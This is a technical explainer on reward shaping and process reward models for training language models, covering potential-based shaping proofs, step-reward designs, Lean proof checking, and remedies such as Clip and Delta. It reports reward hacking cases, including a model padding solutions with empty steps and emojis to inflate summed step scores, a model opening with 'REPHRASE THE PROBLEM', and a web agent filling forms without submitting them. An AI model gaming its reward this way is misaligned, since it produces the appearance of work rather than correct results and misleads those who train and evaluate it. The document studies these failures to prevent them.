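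Preserving the best policy is still a weaker property than being unhackable, as Skalse, Howe, Krasheninnikov and Krueger define it in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*. Formally, two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the average returns under the two rewards.

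Even a small bonus can make a worse policy score higher than a better one. Suppose a second road leads from A to the goal through a state C, also in two moves but with no bonus, and the bonus for moving from A to B is now only 0.5. An agent that always goes through C gets 3.6 with or without the bonus. An agent that always goes to B but turns back half the time gets 3.03 from the goal alone and 3.87 with the bonus. The best policy under the bonus is to go through B and finish, which is also one of the best policies without it. But a learner that began by using C could still raise its training reward by switching to the worse policy of going to B and turning back half the time.

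Skalse and colleagues showed that such conflicts are almost unavoidable over all policies with some randomness. A policy's average return is a sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there, with later steps discounted. Changing the policy slightly changes these weights, and if the two rewards rank policies differently, some small change will raise one sum and lower the other, unless one reward never varies. Rewards that rank policies differently can sometimes avoid conflict when the agent is limited to a finite list of policies, or to policies without randomness, because there are gaps between the available policies.

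Potential-based shaping is one of the few ways to add a step reward that meets this strict standard. It subtracts the same amount from every policy's return, so it cannot change how the policies rank.

### Endings, discounts and changing potentials

The cancellation in the proof depends on several details that are easy to get wrong in practice.

*The potential must be zero where an attempt ends.* Otherwise the agent's return includes an extra γᴺΦ(s_N), and the agent can influence which final state s_N it reaches. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a starting state with zero potential, the first ending gives a return of 1,000γ and the second gives 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore prefers the first ending, despite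 its reward of 0, whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

The final state itself must have zero potential, so that the last move takes back all the potential the agent has accumulated. It is not enough to rule out shaping rewards for moves out of a goal state, as Ng and colleagues had done, or to make the shaping reward for the final move zero, as Grześ had earlier proposed. Under Grześ's earlier proposal, the same difference in potential could occur one state earlier and distort the agent's choice there.

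The condition also applies to attempts cut short by a time limit. Suppose B in the loop example has a potential of 10 and each attempt stops after three moves. An agent that goes from A to B, back to A and then to B again ends with 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, compared with 3.6 for reaching the goal. If B's potential is set to zero when time runs out there, but stays at 10 in attempts that continue, the unfinished attempt is worth 0. This rule would have applied to almost half of the step-rewarded agent's test attempts in the trailer-editing experiment.

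A leftover potential can also mislead agents that have to cooperate. Grześ describes a two-move game in which two agents share 10 if their choices match, lose 10 if they don't, and can get 9 by taking a safer branch. Without discounting, a potential above 20 on the losing outcome makes mismatching the better choice for both agents, so they have no reason to change their behaviour, even though mismatching gives the worst result in the original game.

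*The discount in the shaping reward must match the one in the return.* Parr notes that people sometimes leave it out and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to the correct reward, a small bonus for entering any state with a positive potential. If B has a potential of 10 and γ is 0.9, the extra reward is 1 for each visit to B. Looping is then worth 5.26 and finishing 4.6, the same as under the original bonus. Language-model training often uses no discount, and in that case the simple difference is correct as long as every attempt ends.

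*If potentials depend on actions, the agent must correct for them when it chooses an action.* In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended shaping to potentials Φ(s, a), which let a designer recommend specific actions. Their step reward is γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the next action. The sum of these rewards still telescopes, giving Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a). Because Φ(s, a) can differ between actions, the action with the highest Q′(s, a) may not be the best one for the original goal, so the agent must choose the action with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a).

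Without that correction, good advice can lead the agent to choose the wrong action. At B, finishing is worth 4 and going back is worth 3.24 if the agent behaves optimally afterwards. If the designer recommends finishing by giving it a potential of 2, and gives going back a potential of 0, the shaped values are 2 for finishing and 3.24 for going back. An agent that compares these values directly will go back.

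This complication mostly doesn't arise with language models, because the next state is the existing text plus whatever the model writes next. A scorer can therefore assign a potential to the resulting text instead of to the action.

*A changing potential must cancel against its old value.* Designers often want to improve Φ as training proceeds. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this is safe if the shaping reward is γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t), where t and t′ are the times at which the agent reached s and s′. The potential added when the agent arrives at a state is then the same one subtracted when it leaves, even if Φ has changed in between.

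Using the latest potential function for both terms would break the cancellation. If B's potential were always 1 when the agent arrived and 0 by the time it left, the agent would earn 0.9 on each circuit and lose nothing when it left. Looping would then be worth more than finishing, at 4.74 against 4.5.

### Turning arbitrary advice into a potential

People often find it easier to recommend behaviour than to put a number on every state. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed a way to convert any bonus into a potential in 2015. While the agent learns its main task, it also learns a second value function Φ, using the negative of the advice as the reward. Once Φ has settled, it satisfies

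Φ(s, a) = −advice(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

on average, so the shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) is on average the advice itself.

They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the far corner. The advice was a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. An agent that directly received the bonus discovered a cycle and got worse over time, while an agent with the converted advice learned faster than one with no advice. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the agent didn't need Wiewiora's correction if Φ started at zero, because the correction was the initial value of Φ.

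There was reason to doubt this. If the shaping reward equals the advice on average, adding it has the same long-run effect as adding the advice. The converse of the theorem implies that arbitrary advice can change the best policy.

In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), including Harutyunyan herself, found the mistake in the proof. The initial value is the right correction only for the agent's first action. After that, the correction needs the current value of Φ, which is no longer zero.

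The original experiments had used only helpful advice. Behboudian and colleagues built a two-by-two grid and rewarded the agent for moving away from the goal. The converted advice prevented the agent from finding the best route, even with more exploration, while an agent without advice and an agent that used the proper correction both found it. With helpful advice, however, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Positive advice makes Φ increasingly negative, so the latest correction penalises the recommended action by more than the earlier shaping rewards had encouraged it.

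Their alternative, *policy invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), does not change the reward. The agent learns the value of each action from the original reward and learns Φ separately from the advice. It chooses the action that maximises Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a), where ξ starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount per episode until it reaches 0. The advice influences early behaviour and then has no effect, like the step reward that Zhao and colleagues faded out.

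PIES found the best route despite bad advice and learned faster with good advice. But Behboudian and colleagues tuned how quickly the advice faded, and in the small grid the best settings were 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good. Someone who doesn't know how good the advice is can't choose the setting this way. However, a wrong choice should affect only the speed of learning if training continues long enough after the advice has faded.

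*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* addresses the related problem of exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. These bonuses depend on the agent's whole history, so no fixed function of the state can reproduce them. They can also distract the agent, which may end up watching a screen of random images because it never learns to predict the next one. Forbes and colleagues give the bonuses as usual, then subtract the full amount, adjusted for discounting, at the last step of the attempt. This preserves the best policies as long as the agent's later actions don't affect the size of earlier bonuses.

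The deductions can become very large. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 given 1,000 steps earlier requires a deduction of about 23,000. A more general version of the method avoids the longest delays by cancelling each bonus after a set number of steps.

### Shaping as a starting guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that shaping with a fixed potential has the same effect as changing an agent's initial value estimates. Q-learning keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every state. After each move, it shifts the estimate for the action taken towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Suppose one agent receives shaping rewards, while a second receives none but starts with estimates that are higher by Φ(s) for every action in each state s. If both have the same experiences, their estimates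 change by exactly the same amounts.

For the shaped agent, the gap between the new evidence and the old estimate is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

The second agent's table contains Q + Φ where the first has Q. Its gap is r + γ[max Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)], which is the same expression, so the two tables always differ by Φ(s). This difference is the same for all actions in a state, so any rule that chooses by comparing the actions' estimates will behave identically for both agents.

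Shaping is therefore equivalent to giving the agent an initial estimate of each state's value, which experience then corrects. This helps explain why a bad potential can't change the best policy but can make learning very slow. Wiewiora cites results showing that in goal-reaching tasks, estimates that start too low can make the time to find the goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In environments without randomness, estimates that start too high keep the growth polynomial.

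The equivalence is exact when the agent stores its values in a table. A neural network has no separate entry for each state that a designer could raise, so shaping rewards are still useful there. The equivalence also does not extend to Devlin and Kudenko's changing potentials, which keep adding information after learning has begun.

### Limits on learning speed

Even a perfect potential doesn't guarantee fast learning. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) set Φ to V\* on a 25-by-25 grid, which gave every optimal move a shaped reward of 0 and every other move a negative one. Q-learning agents whose estimates started at 1 or −1 still hadn't settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps. Agents that started at 0 did much better, though their performance took a long time to stabilise.

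The trouble comes from the first update, which raises the estimate for an action only if the shaped reward is above (1 − γ)Q₀, where Q₀ is the starting estimate. With γ = 0.99 and Q₀ = 1, that threshold is 0.01. An optimal move earns 0, so its estimate falls and the agent tries every other action before returning to it. With Q₀ = −1, the threshold is −0.01, so a slightly bad move that earns −0.005 has its estimate raised, and the agent may keep repeating it.

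Müller and Kudenko propose cancelling the effect of the starting estimates by adding a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones. Since the potential of final states must stay at zero, the whole constant shows up in the reward for ending an attempt. This can drive the agent to end attempts early or to avoid ending them, a problem that matters most when attempts are short.

They also point out that a smooth potential can penalize an agent for approaching the goal in small steps. With positive potentials and a discount, a move that raises the potential by δ earns a positive reward only if δ is greater than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ. At a potential of 0.5 with γ = 0.99, each move that raises the potential by less than about 0.005 earns a small penalty.

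The protection against wrong potentials is useful when a trained model supplies the potentials. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) used a small vision-language model to judge which of two images from a simulated robot task was closer to the goal. They trained a scorer on these judgements and used its output, scaled between 0 and 0.9, as the potential. Reaching the goal was worth 1, so the final move always kept a positive reward. Whenever they updated the scorer, they recalculated the shaping rewards for stored experience.

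An earlier method used a scorer like this directly as the reward, so the scorer's errors could change what the agent learned to do. When the scorer is used as a potential instead, the same errors should slow learning but not change which policies are best. Müller and Kudenko report faster learning despite the small model's less accurate labels. A PRM could also be used as a potential, though an agent in training can still spend a long time pursuing states that the PRM overrates.

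### When the learner falls short

The theorem compares optimal policies, but a real agent may never find one. It may stop training too early, explore too little or use a network that can't represent the best policy. Shaping changes which policies the agent tries, and so which one it ends up with, even though it doesn't change how far any given policy falls short of the best.

This effect can be large in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are so rare that random play almost never finds any. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary exploration bonus with versions that preserve the best policy, including PIES and the methods that deduct bonuses later. None of these versions did better than the ordinary bonus, even though that bonus can change the best policy and tends to make agents take needless risks. An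 agent that has barely begun to score gains little from a guarantee that the best policy is unchanged, and removing the bonus can take away its reason to explore.

Forbes and colleagues' own method, ADOPS, changes a bonus only where it would make a worse action look better than a best one, or the reverse. The total bonus can therefore depend on what the agent does, which potential-based shaping does not allow, and ADOPS outperformed the ordinary bonus. Forbes and colleagues also proved that some safe step rewards can't be written in their general potential-based form. This doesn't contradict the converse, because ADOPS uses estimates of how good each action is in the specific environment. In practice the agent's own networks supply those estimates, so the protection depends on their accuracy.

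Common engineering steps can also interfere with the cancellation. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews twelve families of methods and examines when their guarantees hold with stored experience, learned value estimates and reward normalisation. Researchers still don't know how fast a shaping reward can change without destabilising the learner.

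Clipping, which limits each reward to a fixed range, is a simple case. Suppose an agent climbs in four moves, earning 0.5 for each, then loses 2 when it falls back to the start. Without discounting, its net gain per circuit is zero. If the training code clips every reward to between −1 and 1, the agent loses 1 for the fall instead of 2 and gains 1 per circuit, like the bicycle.

The training algorithm also determines whether shaping has any effect. In basic GRPO, all the attempts in a group start from the same problem, so without discounting, shaping subtracts the same Φ(s₀) from each attempt's total reward. If one attempt in four is correct and the problem's potential is 0.3, the totals change from 1, 0, 0 and 0 to 0.7, −0.3, −0.3 and −0.3. The correct attempt is still 0.75 above the average and the others are still 0.25 below it, so shaping doesn't change the update.

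Shaping can help only if the algorithm scores each step by the rewards that follow it. The return from a line onward is then the outcome minus the potential of the text before that line. Suppose the potential is 0.4 before one line and 0.7 before the next, and the attempt fails. The two lines get −0.4 and −0.7, so the line written when success looked more likely gets the larger penalty. Averaged over many attempts, these adjustments don't change the direction of training, but they can make the estimates less noisy if the potential predicts success well.

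## Correct steps and steps that make progress

Potential-based shaping works best when the potential predicts success, but many step scorers measure something else, such as whether a line contains a mistake. A step score can have at least four meanings:

- *Correctness*: the step contains no error.
- *Value*, V(s): the chance of success from the text written before the step.
- *Q-value*, Q(s, a): the chance of success once the step has been added.
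- *Advantage*, Q(s, a) − V(s): how much the step changed that chance.

The PRM800K labels measure correctness, at least when neutral steps count as positive. The soft labels in *Math-Shepherd* estimate Q-values. Here is a correct solution to the earlier problem, 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5, with invented success rates for a solver that starts with a 60 percent chance:

| Line | Correctness | Value before the line | Q-value | Advantage |
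|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x − 6 = 2x + 5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2x + 5 = 3x − 6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| x = 11 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 3 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

The middle line is correct but makes no progress, since it only swaps the two sides. Deleting it lowers the first three totals to 2, 1.4 and 1.8, and leaves the total advantage at 0.4.

A false step can also have a high Q-value, as "there are 2 days in a day" probably did in the face-mask problem. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that step rewards should help a model reach the correct final answer, because it may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to get there. That is reasonable if the aim is accurate final answers. If the aim is sound reasoning, the steps still need a correctness score, though a solver can get full marks on it by making no claims that could be wrong.

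### Why summed Q-values reward delay

Suppose a solver has an 80 percent chance of success from its current line. If it writes five idle lines that leave this chance unchanged, their Q-values add up to 5 × 0.8 = 4.0. If it instead solves the problem in two lines with Q-values of 0.9 and 1.0, the total is 1.9, or 2.9 with an outcome reward of 1. A much larger outcome reward would make finishing worthwhile, but the solver could still write idle lines before collecting it.

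Rewarding the change in value removes this incentive. The five idle lines get no reward, and the two useful ones get 0.1 each. Over a whole attempt, the changes add up to the final result minus the starting chance, as in potential-based shaping.

### What step rewards add to outcomes

If the step rewards add up to the outcome minus a constant, a learner may gain little from receiving them separately. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved a version of this in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* for a learner that works from n recorded attempts of H steps each. The learner receives the reward for every step under process supervision, but only the sum of those rewards, which lies between 0 and 1, under outcome supervision.

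The proof relies on two main assumptions. The learner has a list of candidate reward functions that includes the true one, and the recorded attempts cover the steps that other policies would take. The *coverage coefficient* C is the largest ratio, across states and actions, of how often a new policy takes an action in a state to how often the policy that produced the data did.

The learner uses half the data to find the candidate whose step rewards best add up to the recorded totals. It then fills in the missing step rewards in the other half and runs any algorithm designed for process supervision. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated return of a policy is wrong by at most a constant times

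H^(3/2) √(C log(|R|/δ) / n),

where |R| is the number of candidates. To keep this bound the same for attempts twice as long, the learner needs eight times as many of them. That is expensive, but the cost is polynomial in H, whereas earlier analyses suggested that it could be exponential.

The exponential factor came from comparing whole attempts. Suppose the recorded policy chose between two actions by a coin toss at each of 20 steps, and a new policy always chooses the first. If the state is the step number, the new policy takes each of its actions twice as often as the recorded policy did, but it produces its full sequence of 20 actions about a million times as often.

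Avoiding that comparison is difficult because errors can cancel. The estimated rewards might be 0.5 too high in the first half of every recorded attempt and 0.5 too low in the second half, so every total is right. A new policy might then combine a beginning and an ending whose errors don't cancel.

Jia and colleagues rule this out for states that the recorded attempts visit often. What happens after a state depends only on that state, so the data combines different routes into it with different routes out. If the routes in had accumulated different errors, no route out could cancel them all, and some totals would be wrong. The accumulated error must therefore be nearly the same whichever way the agent arrived. States where this fails are rare in the data, and coverage keeps them rare under the new policy. Individual step rewards can still be wrong, but their errors roughly cancel over the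 attempt, as the terms of a potential-based shaping reward do.

The result is weaker for language models than it first appears. A model's state is all the text so far, so two different solutions never arrive at the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of steps then becomes essentially coverage of whole attempts. In the coin-toss example, C would rise from 2 to about a million. A learner with step rewards faces the same coverage problem, so outcome supervision is still not much worse, but the theorem no longer guarantees that either learner will succeed with a practical amount of data.

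The theorem also concerns recorded data, so it doesn't help a learner that hasn't yet found its first right answer. Its step rewards are parts of the outcome reward, but a human label marking "there are 2 days in a day" as false is not, and no number of correct final answers would supply that label.

### Why advantages preserve the goal

The second result in the same paper is that the advantages of any fixed policy μ are valid step rewards for training a different policy π. Let V^μ(s) be the value of state s under μ. On average, when π takes action a_h in state s_h and receives reward r_h, the advantage of that action under μ is

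A^μ(s_h, a_h) = r_h + V^μ(s_(h+1)) − V^μ(s_h).

Over an attempt this telescopes to the total reward minus V^μ(s₁). Let J(π) be the average return of π. Averaging over the attempts that π makes gives

J(π) − J(μ) = E_π[A^μ(s₁, a₁) + … + A^μ(s_H, a_H)].

This is the *performance difference lemma*, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. Since J(μ) doesn't depend on π, the policy with the highest total advantage also has the highest return. If the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the step reward S(π) equals P(π) − P(μ), so it can't rise while the chance of success falls. This is true even if μ is very bad at solving problems.

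Q-values have no such guarantee. Jia and colleagues show this with a two-step problem in which the agent first moves to b or c, for no reward, and then chooses between two actions. At b the actions pay 1 and 0, and at c they pay 2/3 and 1/2. The reference policy μ goes to b and would choose the worse action in either place. If the agent being trained always makes the better second choice, its two routes score as follows:

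| Route | Actual return | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through b | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Through c | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

An agent that maximises summed Q-values goes through c and loses 1/3. Both routes take two steps, so delay doesn't cause the loss. The agent receives 1/2 for moving to c because μ would later collect that amount, and it receives credit again when it collects a reward itself.

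The guarantee for advantages assumes that the scores are exact. With a learned scorer, even the policy that maximises the scores can fall short of the best return by up to 2H√C times the scorer's root-mean-square error. Here C now compares all possible policies with the data used to measure that error. For 20 steps, C = 4 and an error of only 0.01, the bound is 0.8, which is nearly useless when returns lie between 0 and 1. This is a worst case, but small errors can add up when they don't telescope.

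### Measuring progress with a second model

Training on the sum of exact advantages, like potential-based shaping, doesn't change the average direction of learning.

Setlur and colleagues wanted a step reward that did. They measure progress with a separate model, the *prover* μ, and give each step the score

Q^π(s, a) + αA^μ(s, a),

where π is the model in training and α sets the weight on the prover's advantage. If the prover were π itself, the score would be (1 + α)Q^π(s, a) minus a term that is the same for every possible next step. That would only make the ordinary outcome update larger.

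The prover's chance of success also has to differ between π's good steps and its bad ones. In one of the paper's examples, a model has to solve 4x + 3y = 25 and 7x + 6y = 49. One possible step correctly eliminates y, and another wrongly claims that 10x + 9y = 25. A very strong prover recovers from the mistake and solves the problem anyway, so neither step changes its chance of success. A weaker prover continues from the false equation to a wrong answer, so its chance of success is lower after the wrong step. A prover that nearly always fails doesn't distinguish the steps either, because its chance of success is close to zero after both.

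One way to make a somewhat stronger prover is to let π try K times and count a success if any attempt is right. This turns a success rate of q into 1 − (1 − q)^K. If two steps leave π with success rates of 0.3 and 0.1, the gap is 0.2. With K = 4, the rates become 0.76 and 0.34, and the gap grows to 0.42. With K = 32, they are almost 1 and 0.97, and the gap shrinks to 0.03. In search experiments with a small model, Setlur and colleagues found that K = 4 worked better than 2 or 32.

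The performance difference lemma does not cover Setlur and colleagues' method, because the method credits a step with its own advantage under the prover but not with the advantages of later steps. Suppose π would succeed 90 percent of the time after step X and 70 percent after step Y, while the prover's chance of success would fall from 40 to 20 percent after X and rise from 40 to 60 percent after Y. With α = 1, X scores 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and Y scores 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, so training favours the step that is worse for π. Their theory therefore requires a prover that doesn't disagree too much with π about which steps are good. In their reinforcement learning experiments, α was 5 for the smaller model and 3 for the larger, which gives such disagreements considerable weight.

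They also tried using the prover's Q-value in place of its advantage. Across several runs, the model learned to begin its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". When asked how many four-person committees a club of 25 could form, it wrote that line, then the right formula, then a wrong answer. A strong prover can solve a rephrased problem as easily as the original, so the line got a high Q-value but would have had an advantage near zero.

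This failure differs from the idling example because the method doesn't add up the prover's scores over later steps. If each update considered every possible next step, Q-values and advantages would have the same effect, since they differ by the same amount for all steps from one state. But training samples only a few steps, so a harmless opening line with a high score gets reinforced whenever it appears, and the model can settle on it before finding anything better.

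Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters on MATH. Adding prover advantages improved accuracy by more than 7 percent over outcome rewards alone, and training needed about a sixth as many samples. The trained models also solved more of the problems that the original model had failed in 256 attempts. The best prover for both models was the original 2-billion-parameter model, even though both soon became better at solving problems than it was.

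The sixfold saving leaves out the computation needed to build the scorer. Its training data came from more than 300,000 partial solutions, each with about 20 continuations, or some 6 million continuations in total. The smaller model's entire reinforcement learning run used 10,000 batches of 32, or 320,000 attempts. A developer could reuse the scorer over many runs, but for a single run outcome rewards might well have needed less computation. The models also wrote at most 512 tokens per solution, far fewer than current reasoning models write, so the gains may not carry over to long attempts.

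### Exact checking in Lean

Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Its proofs consist largely of *tactics*, commands that transform what remains to be proved. Steps can therefore be scored without a trained PRM.

In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) trained two 7-billion-parameter models this way, using GRPO with four attempts per theorem. If a proof passes, every tactic in it scores 1. If it fails, the valid tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the faulty tactic and everything after it score −0.1. The algorithm subtracts the group's success rate from each tactic's score and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage, but only at the tactic's first token. When all four attempts fail, plain GRPO provides no learning signal, but these scores still penalise errors more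 than valid tactics.

For one of the models, STP-Lean, these are the percentages of theorems proved within 64 attempts on two benchmarks, MiniF2F and ProofNet:

| Further training | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| Outcome rewards only | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| Tactic rewards only | 56.8% | 17.9% |
| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% |

The combination did best on MiniF2F, but it beat outcome rewards by only 1.3 points, with standard deviations of about half a point. The drop on ProofNet with tactic rewards alone may be a case of decoupling, although with 32 attempts the same model beat the untrained one, 18.3 to 17.2 percent. The name "tactic rewards only" is also slightly misleading, because a tactic's score depends on whether the whole proof passes.

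Another experiment by Kim and Yun suggests that checking individual tactics contributed little to the gain. They gave every tactic in a failed proof the same score of −0.1, so the tactic reward no longer depended on which tactics were valid. The model still proved 58.7 percent of the MiniF2F theorems within 64 attempts, and with 32 attempts it did slightly better than the full method. On ProofNet it did about one percentage point worse than the full method with either number of attempts. Much of the MiniF2F improvement may therefore have come from putting extra weight on the outcome at the start of each tactic.

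Exact checking also accepts correct steps that are useless. One problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad is to find every function f on the integers satisfying f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)). The trained model substituted nine pairs of small numbers for a and b, simplified the results and then called `omega`, a tactic for linear integer arithmetic that couldn't handle the remaining goal. Lean correctly accepted the substitutions and rejected `omega`. Kim and Yun note that their method therefore penalised only the last step, although the whole approach was unproductive.

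The scoring rule could also, in principle, let a model score higher by writing a proof that is slow to check than by writing one that fails quickly. Proofs that take Lean more than 15 seconds to check count as failures, but their tactics score 0, while a valid tactic in an ordinary failed proof scores −0.05. Kim and Yun don't report that the models exploited this, and average proof length stayed stable.

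Kim and Yun interpret their scores as a rough form of potential-based shaping but say this doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Two proof attempts can begin with the same tactic, which scores 1 if the rest of the attempt succeeds and −0.05 if it doesn't. A fixed potential would have to give that tactic the same reward in both attempts, because the states before and after it are the same.

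Lean could help measure progress more directly. A model could try to complete the proof several times from just before a tactic and several times from just after it, with Lean checking every completion. The difference in success rates would estimate the tactic's advantage, and for the nine substitutions it would probably be close to zero. But this would take many more attempts, and the estimate would depend on the model writing the completions, because the same tactic may help one model and not another.

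## Adding, splitting and merging steps to raise the score

A scorer gives each step a number, and the training code combines those numbers into a reward, most simply by adding them, averaging them or dividing each one by the number of steps. Each of these methods affects how many steps a solver learns to write, even if every individual score is reasonable.

Take a solution of k steps with an average score of r̄, to which the solver adds m more steps with an average score of ū. If the original scores stay the same, the reward changes as follows:

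| How the scores combine | Change in reward | Padding pays if its average score is |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | mū | above 0 |
| Sum, minus a fixed c per step | m(ū − c) | above c |
| Average | m(ū − r̄)/(k + m) | above r̄ |

In the earlier hypothetical example, the PRM scored the steps of the wrong algebra solution 0.98, 0.97 and 0.04, which add up to 1.99 and average 0.66. Adding three filler lines that scored 0.5 each would raise the sum to 3.49 but lower the average to 0.58. If each filler line scored 0.9 instead, the sum would rise to 4.69 and the average to 0.78.

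### Padding under a sum

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, gave an early demonstration of how summing step scores affects training. They used PPO to train a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with checkable answers. A correct answer added 5 to the reward, and each step added its PRM score, between 0 and 1. The PRM was trained on hard labels based on eight continuations per step, as in *Math-Shepherd*.

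With the success reward alone, accuracy on MATH rose from 24.90 to 30.58 percent. With step scores added, it fell to 11.16 percent after the first of five passes through the training data, and fell further after that. Accuracy on sampled answers, which are closer to what the model writes during training, also ended lower, at 14.68 percent compared with 16.79 before training. The solutions kept getting longer and their step reward kept rising, so step reward had decoupled from accuracy.

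One problem was to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The trained model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula" without doing any of these things, and each scored above 0.9. Later steps were single words or an emoji. The solution scored 146.42 in total, and a correct answer could have contributed only 5 of that.

The PRM gave low scores, between 0.12 and 0.20, to the last few steps, including "Step nothing". But because the reward is the sum of the step scores, any score above zero increases it, so forty worthless steps at 0.13 each add more reward than a right answer. A better PRM would have slowed the padding, but only one that gave useless steps exactly zero would have removed the incentive to pad.

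Web agents can do much the same. *What Broke & Why* reports that separate rewards for each action led an agent to keep filling in form fields without ever submitting the form.

Gao and colleagues also added the score of an outcome reward model (ORM) to the success reward, which left accuracy at 30.57 percent. They suggest that an ORM adds nothing when the answer can be checked exactly.

### Why length penalties failed

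Gao and colleagues compared possible remedies by checking whether each reward gave padded solutions a higher score than the originals. They padded finished solutions by adding empty steps such as "Step done", repeating a step from the middle, or repeating the final sentence giving the answer.

Even with a length penalty, the padded version could still score higher in all three tests. Subtracting a fixed amount per step only raises the score a step needs before repeating it increases the total. With a penalty of 0.5, repeating a step that scores 0.9 still adds 0.4 each time. A penalty large enough to stop this would also make most legitimate steps lower the total. The formula in the paper's appendix multiplies the penalty by the step's number, so under that formula padding raises the total until the penalty exceeds the step's score.

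Dividing the scores by the number of steps worked better, but it also gave the padded version a higher score once the final sentence appeared enough times. This follows from the table above if a plain statement of the right answer scores higher than the average step.

Another approach is to subtract the average score from each step's score. *ProRL* (2026) does this for a system that recommends a sequence of items, so that an extra step of average quality earns nothing. But an above-average step still earns something, and a solver can learn to write easy steps that score well. Gao and colleagues tried a similar normalisation that also divides by the standard deviation. Accuracy held at 29.66 percent after two passes through the data but fell to 12.36 percent after five.

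### Clip and Delta

Their own remedies put a ceiling on the total reward. Let r_k be the PRM's score for step k in a solution of K steps. *Clip* replaces it with

min(r_k − η, 0),

where η is a threshold chosen in advance. Steps that score above η earn nothing and the rest lose something, so extra steps can never help.

*Delta* replaces each score with the difference between it and the next one:

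- r_k − r_(k+1) for every step up to the third-last,
- r_(K−1) for the second-last step,
- 0 for the last step, which the success reward already covers.

Here is what each method does to four invented scores, with η = 0.85:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM score | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Clip | 0 | −0.25 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Delta | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 |
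| Clip, then Delta | 0.25 | −0.2 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Under Delta the differences telescope, and the total is always the score of the first step, however many steps follow it.

Both methods prevented the collapse. These are the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH, first when it always takes the most likely next token and then when it samples:

| Training reward | Most likely answer | Sampled answer |
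|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Success only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Success + step scores, first pass | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Success + Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Success + Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Success + Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

The gain over the success reward alone is small. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on five other models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The combined method improved the most likely answer by 0.2 to 0.9 points in five of the six models, including the first, and made it 0.4 points worse in the other. Sampled answers improved in all six, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The step scores therefore improved results once padding no longer raised the reward, but by far less than they had worsened them before.

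### Delta and the shaping theorem

Delta can change the best policy, even though it telescopes like potential-based shaping. The reward for a step depends on the score of the next step, so the potential depends on the action as well as the state. In the earlier notation, Φ(s, a) is minus the PRM's score for step a, or zero for the last step. Potentials that depend on actions preserve the goal only with Wiewiora's correction, which Gao and colleagues don't apply.

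They prove that the return from any step except the last is

r_k + 5 × (1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0).

The return no longer includes the PRM's scores for later steps, but it still includes the step's own score. Training therefore favours a step that scores 0.5 higher than an alternative unless it lowers the chance of success by more than 0.1. For example, an opening that scores 0.95 and leads to the right answer 40 percent of the time has an average return of 2.95. An opening that scores 0.45 and leads to the right answer 48 percent of the time has an average return of 2.85, so training favours the first opening even though it succeeds less often.

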